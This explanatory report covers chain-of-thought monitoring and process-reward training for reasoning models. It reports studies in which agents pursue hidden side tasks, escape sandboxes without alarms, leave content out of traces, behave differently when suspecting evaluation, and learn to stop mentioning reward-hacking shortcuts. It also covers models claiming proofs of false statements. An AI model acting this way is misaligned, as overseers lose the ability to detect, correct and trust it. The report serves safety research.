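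METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also found that traces can be very useful. In its tests, agents tried to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When the agent was GPT-5, access to the trace raised monitors' catch rate by over 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's traces, but monitors also caught it very often without them, which left less room for improvement.

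### What AISI found in December 2026

UK AISI has tracked these abilities while testing models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) presents the same findings for a general audience.

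*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

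In another test, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. Because an attempt counted as a success only if the model both got out and avoided notice, part of the increase may come from models getting better at escaping, rather than from the monitor missing more.

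The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A detection rate measured in testing, whether high or low, may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

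OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the system card, reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But as models improve, more tasks need little reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Korbak, by then at OpenAI, as writing that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now".

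### The dispute over what traces are

Some researchers object to treating a trace as a record of thinking at all. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued this in a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, the group found that models did as well on a formal reasoning task when it replaced the correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones. It also found that models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced invalid traces along with correct solutions.

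Kambhampati calls chain-of-thought text "mumblings", like the words people mutter to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that a model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the extra tokens make it more likely to retrieve a suitable continuation from what it learned in training. The meaning of the words may be incidental to this process.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. He says the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a person would, and that anyone who doubts it can read the chain of thought: "You can just go and look at it." But the released text is only a rewritten summary. OpenAI hasn't published raw traces from its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy.

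Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose group studied the unintended rules in ConceptARC, claims more modestly that writing a trace improves accuracy, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of the text could be removed.

Mitchell's position has the broadest support. Zhao and colleagues found that many reasoning steps in several open models had almost no effect on the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it hadn't used. Neither result covers the strongest closed models, but the health questions show that GPT-6 Astra can also leave out what influenced it.

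Kambhampati's experiments support the claim that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They undermine the assumption that readers can understand the text a model relies on, at least for the models and task his group tested. They don't show that the traces of large commercial models are meaningless. The researchers *Quanta Magazine* interviewed, including Kambhampati, accepted that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest products.

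The monitoring results count against the strongest version of his view. If the words were unrelated to what a model was doing, reading them could not have raised the detection rate for side tasks by over 50 percentage points. For monitoring, the text only has to vary with the model's behaviour, whether or not it counts as thinking. Ericsson and Simon could similarly use verbal protocols as data without trusting people's theories about their own minds.

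A rewritten summary of the model's reasoning isn't enough evidence for Bubeck's claim that the model reasons like a person. Even a raw trace would show only what the model wrote, not whether it used those steps to reach its answer.

### When training penalises what a trace reveals

Training can also weaken any connection between a trace and the model's behaviour. For example, a developer who wants a model to stop taking shortcuts might penalise it whenever its written reasoning mentions one.

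In a hypothetical example, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks before the penalty and openly discusses 90 of them in its traces. After the penalty, it takes 80 and discusses 40. A developer who watched only the traces would see shortcuts fall by 56%, although they actually fell by 20%. Even a perfect reader of the traces would miss one shortcut in ten before the penalty and half of them after it.

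*CoT Monitoring* reports that in OpenAI's experiments, adding a trace monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the pressure was light. Under too much pressure, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing their intentions in the trace.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* suggests that the damage depends on whether a reward for the trace conflicts with what the model needs to write to do the task. In one experiment, a model that had to track coin flips under a length penalty began to use abbreviations so short that readers could no longer tell what they stood for. In the invented example, the conflict is that shortcuts still help the model earn its reward, while writing about them reduces that reward.

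A fall in the number of flags after training may therefore mean that the model has stopped misbehaving, or only that it has stopped writing about it. To find out which, a developer needs to measure the behaviour without relying on the trace, for example by checking the submitted code for known shortcuts.

### How many flags are right

A monitor can have respectable error rates and still be wrong most of the times it flags an answer. Suppose it reads 1,000 answers, of which 50, or 5%, came from leaks. It flags 70% of those, or 35, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or 47.5 on average. Only 35 of the 82.5 flags, about 42%, are right. If just 1% of the answers came from leaks, about 12% of the same monitor's flags would be right.

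Using odds makes it easier to extend the calculation to a second test. Before the monitor reads anything, the odds that an answer came from a leak are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag is 14 times as likely on a leaked answer as on any other (70% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 14 to 19. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the answer, the odds rise by another factor of 14, to 196 to 19, which is a probability of about 91%.

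The table compares two ways of combining the tests.

| Rule | Leaks flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 35 | 47.5 | 42% | 15 |
| Both tests must flag the answer | 24.5 | 2.4 | 91% | 25.5 |
| Either test may flag the answer | 45.5 | 92.6 | 33% | 4.5 |

Requiring both flags suits an auditor who wants to accuse a model of copying, but it misses over half the leaks. Accepting either flag suits a first screening, where a false alarm does little harm. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again.

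These figures assume that the two tests err independently. The same wording is likely to mislead a second language model reading the same trace. If the second model agrees with 90% of the first monitor's correct flags and half of its false alarms, 31.5 correct flags and 23.75 false ones remain, so only 57% are right. A better second test uses evidence that doesn't depend on what the audited model writes about its method, such as a rerun with a wrong answer in place of the leaked one.

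An average detection rate also doesn't show where the misses occur. With a 70% rate overall, the monitor might catch 34 of 40 leaks in answers with long traces but only one of ten in answers with almost empty traces. If 100 of the 1,000 answers have almost empty traces, the auditor could run the second test on all of those as well as on the flagged answers. The extra runs would cover nine of the 15 leaks the monitor missed. A random sample of unflagged answers would need about 550 runs to cover the same number.

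## Deciding which steps to reward in training

With process supervision, developers try to shape a model's reasoning by rewarding good steps during training, whereas a monitor looks for bad reasoning after the model has learned to reason. Each rewarded step needs a label, and there may be millions of steps, so developers usually label a sample and train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict the labels. An outcome reward model learns to predict only whether the final answer is right.

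Labels for reasoning steps can come from people, automatic tests of where a step leads, a judge model or a formal proof checker. They measure whether a step is correct, useful or justified. They don't measure insight directly, and an insight can fail on usefulness and justification.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school word problems. Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labelled incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels.

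The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. In each case below, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

| How the model was trained | How the solution was selected | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
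| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation did, but the reasoning behind them was worse. The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% trace error rate would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

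Uesato and colleagues report a result that favours outcome labels. Their outcome reward models learned only from final answers, but the models' scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the answer labels. Using such a model as the training reward cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. On simple word problems, sound steps are probably the best clue that an answer is right. They warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

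In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. Steps were labelled positive if they were correct and reasonable, negative if they were incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if they were ambiguous. For each test problem, a fixed model generated 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The process reward model, which was trained on the step labels, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

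The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and matched data, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better. But they never used these rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment therefore shows that step labels help to choose between solutions, without testing whether they teach a model to reason better.

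The wording of the instructions affects whether a labeller accepts a lucky guess. If "The answer is 53" is correct, it contains no major mistake by the 2022 definition, because nothing needs undoing. By the 2023 definition, a labeller could reject the guess as unreasonable, but could also reject a sound idea on the same grounds because it looks unpromising.

The scoring rule also matters. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If every step is given a probability of 0.98, a five-step argument scores 0.90 and an equally sound check of 40 cases scores 0.45. The rule favours a short insight over a long search, but it also favours solutions that leave out steps.

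### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with an automatic test. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A "soft" label is the share of those continuations that succeed, and a "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one does.

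In the corridor with 1,000 lockers where only the odd-numbered students walk through, the answer is 53, which is 31 squares plus 22 numbers that are twice a square. The table shows scores for three possible first steps, with invented results for the continuations.

| Step | Continuations that reach 53 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The open lockers are the squares and the numbers that are twice a square." | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
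| "The answer is 53." | 8 of 8 | 1 | Correct |
| "The answer is 62." | 0 of 8 | 0 | Incorrect |

The first step is a sound reduction that removes nearly all the work, but six of the eight continuations then miscount, for instance by assuming there are also 31 numbers of the second kind, which gives 62. The second step is a correct guess with no reasoning, and every continuation repeats it. The soft label therefore gives the guess four times the reward of the insight. Both steps get the same hard label here, but a step with a one-in-four success rate has a 10% chance that all eight continuations fail (0.75<sup>8</sup>), in which case it would be labeled incorrect.

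Training on these labels won't always favour guessing, because a wrong guess gets no reward. A model that guesses correctly one time in 50 gets an average reward of 0.02, much less than the 0.25 for the reduction. Guessing gets the higher average reward once its chance of being right exceeds one in four, which is easy on a yes-or-no question such as the chessboard puzzle, or on a famous problem. If the answer has leaked into the prompt, the completer can use it too, so even an irrelevant first step may score 8/8.

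A better completer would count correctly and raise the reduction's label to 8/8, although the step would be unchanged. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the label estimates the completer's chance of reaching the answer, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives real examples of both errors. A scorer trained on such labels gave a very low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base three to 23, and a high score to the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds that reasoning models make the problem worse, because a completer that notices and repairs a mistake makes the mistaken step look right.

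Zhang and colleagues measured the damage by training reward models on labels from different sources. They tested how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution (F1, out of 100) and how often it picked a correct answer from eight.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
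| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three reward models rank in the opposite order in the last two columns. A developer who chose the model that was best at picking answers would have chosen the worst one at finding errors. A plain majority vote picked answers better than all three models (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels.

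Generating continuations also takes a lot of computing. In *Beyond the First Error*, labelling nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 chips. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computing needed with a binary search. The search tests the middle step, then moves to the first half if no continuation succeeds and to the second half otherwise, so a 32-step solution needs about five tests. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the resulting labels as marking every step before the first error as correct and every later step as incorrect. This assumes that a solution goes wrong at a single point, which is a poor fit for partial solutions that the model can finish only some of the time.

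### Judge models and proof checkers

A judge model reads a step and decides whether it is good. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) require a good step to be correct, relevant, sensible in direction and easy to verify. If verifying a step takes extensive effort, the judge should mark it "bad". A correct but redundant step is "OK". Under these rules, an insightful leap can score below a routine case because it is harder to check.

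Judging whole proofs avoids some of this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to write proofs supervised by a verifier. The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had graded. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

The verifier also had a loophole, since it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. So Shao and colleagues trained another checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though these figures come from the same kind of checker that supplied the reward.

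The proof-writing model also grades its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assessment.

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model's self-assessment rates it as worthless for the right reasons, and nothing if the self-assessment rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help. It produced many reports on each proof, checked any reported flaws, and gave full marks if it confirmed none. With heavy computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs. Under this grading, a complete case check earns as much as an elegant argument,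 but an insight with missing details earns only half marks.

A formal checker such as Lean is stricter and rejects any proof with missing details. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends automatic checking to individual steps outside mathematics, using programs to check each step instead of a reward model to predict its quality. These checks are harder to game, but each covers only what its author specified, so a check that a step returns a whole number would accept the wrong whole number.

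The next table works out what each source of reward would do in four cases.

| Source of reward | Valid leap with missing details | Complete case check | Lucky guess | Leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Full reward if the answer is right | Full reward | Full reward | Full reward |
| People | Depends on whether they can follow it | Positive | Passes if it only has to be true; may fail if it has to be reasonable | As for a guess, unless plausible working hides it |
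| Continuations | Low if the completer can't finish | May start low, then rises as fewer cases remain | 8/8 | 8/8, perhaps from the first step |
| Judge model | Loses marks if checking it is too hard | Good, or merely acceptable | Fails if the judge wants a reason | Hard to spot behind plausible working |
| Proof checker | Fails until the model fills in the details | Passes | Fails without a proof | Fails without a proof, though a leaked proof passes |

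### What a model may learn from these rewards

There is good evidence that success-based labels can reward guesses and false steps, but the claim that models trained on those labels will guess more is an inference. Zhang and colleagues do report a related drift in existing process reward models, which gave many of their lowest scores to the final answer step. This suggests that the reward models had gone back to judging answers.

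Requiring small, explicit steps can count against unfamiliar methods. To grade the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), researchers at ETH Zurich had Gemini 3.1 Pro write marking schemes from reference solutions. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that some schemes were so rigid that they excluded minor variations of valid approaches, and the team heavily revised most of them. This evidence is only about grading, but one could argue that training on such schemes would discourage insight. An obvious objection is that a model can notice the colours on the chessboard and then explain the idea in five small steps, so the requirement mainly penalises leaps that are hard to spell out.

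The case against length penalties also rests on argument. A model that squares 11 numbers and asserts that the other 88 behave the same way writes less than one that checks all 99, and gets the same right answer. A length penalty rewards this omission just as it would reward a real shortcut. The unreadable abbreviations in the coin-flip experiment are a different failure, but they show that a model can save tokens without finding a better method.

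A developer might instead reward text that a judge finds insightful. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly against learned step scorers can exploit the scorers' quirks without reasoning any better. The same problem plausibly extends to judging insight, though this is an extrapolation. DeepSeek-R1, for example, once labelled the announcement of a final answer as a creative step. A model could learn to write "the key is a hidden symmetry" above an ordinary search, much as a model penalised for mentioning shortcuts can learn to stop mentioning them.

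### Grading answers and steps together

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how often right answers come with bad reasoning. They used IneqMath, whose 200 test problems come from olympiad medallists. Some problems involve deciding which relation holds between two expressions, and others involve finding the best possible constant. A simple example of the second kind is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) whenever a and b are positive.

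Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, and 2 is the right answer, but one case doesn't prove that the inequality holds for every other pair. Someone who tried only a = 1, b = 4 would have guessed 2.5. The proof uses the fact that (√a − √b)<sup>2</sup> is never negative, which rearranges to a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

One judge model checked the final answer. Four others each checked for one type of error: conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, improper rounding or wrong calculations. A solution had to pass all five checks. Three of the step judges agreed with human labels on 91–96% of solutions, but the calculation judge agreed on only 71%. Across 29 models, 85.0% of solutions had logical gaps and 59.7% drew conclusions from a few examples, while only 6.8% had calculation errors.

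The IneqMath leaderboard includes later models, up to August 2025.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% |
| o3 (40,000-token limit) | 72.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 (30,000-token limit) | 66.5% | 47.0% |

Grok 4 had the most right answers of any model on the leaderboard but far fewer sound solutions than GPT-5. Part of that gap may come from presentation. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4 often gave an answer with little explanation, and a judge can't credit steps that the model doesn't show. A low score therefore means that the written solution doesn't justify the answer, whatever the model did before writing it.

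MathArena began with new competition problems to avoid testing recall. Balunovic and colleagues warned that a model can get a final answer through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration, so they also graded proofs. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four final-answer contests but scored 38% on the 2025 IMO proofs. The IMO problems were also harder, so IneqMath provides a cleaner comparison by grading the same solutions twice.

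The weakness has since largely disappeared on competition proofs. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 contest, and MathArena has replaced its competitions with questions from new research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report these scores from autumn 2026.

| Model | Final answers | Response to false claims | Proofs in Lean |
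|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

In the middle test, the prompt asks the model to try to prove a false statement. The model gets full marks for saying the statement is false, two-thirds for admitting that it has no proof, and nothing for claiming one. A model that always admitted it had no proof would score 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon beats Opus 5.5 on final answers but scores well below 66.7% on this test, so a high rate of right answers is a poor guide to whether a model's proofs can be trusted. The three tests use different problems, so the differences between columns don't measure how many right answers lack a proof.

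One earlier question, for example, asked for the smallest fraction of points that is always enough to delete to break every loop in certain networks of one-way links. Only 10.4% of attempts gave the right answer, 3/7. Those attempts found a seven-point network showing that the fraction can't be smaller, but none correctly proved that 3/7 is always enough, and some cited results that don't exist. Rewarding only the final answer would have given these incomplete arguments the same credit as complete proofs.

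Judges of proofs can also be too generous. On the 2026 USAMO, human graders and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%. If a developer used Gemini's scores as the reward, training would reward proofs with errors that Gemini had missed. To address this, Dekoninck and colleagues took the lowest score from three judges, then reviewed the solutions by hand.

### When the route matters less

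Step labels may be a waste of money if a checker guarantees everything the user needs from a result. Uesato and colleagues found that outcome supervision gave similar answer accuracy to step supervision with less labelling. Outcome rewards also let a model use methods that a labeller would discourage. Tsimerman found the key idea of the unit distance disproof scary, so a labeller might well have marked it as unreasonable.

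This argument is strongest when the output is itself a proof, as with a valid tiling, the factors of a large number or a counterexample. MathArena's tests included a false claim about a puzzle that involves switching off lights on a network. A square of four lights refutes the claim, and nearly every model found that square by checking small cases, which was all the task required. Claude Opus 4.6 once gave a supposed proof of the false claim instead.

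Lean proofs also qualify, provided the formal statement matches what the user meant. In MathArena's Lean test, a program stops the model from altering the formal statement, and someone experienced in Lean compares that statement with the claim in the paper. If either check were missing, a model could earn the reward by proving something easier.

The argument fails when the checker covers only part of what matters, for example when it checks only a final number or runs a program on a few tests. It also fails for teaching, where the explanation is the product, and for an agent that could reach its goal by breaking into another computer, where the method causes the harm. Nor does it hold for developers who rely on traces to catch misconduct.

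A developer who wants insight could still use outcome rewards by choosing new problems that are too large to search within the token limit. Recalled answers and written brute force would then rarely be rewarded, and no judge would have to decide which text looked insightful. A short program could still search many of these problems, so the developer would also have to limit how long programs can run.
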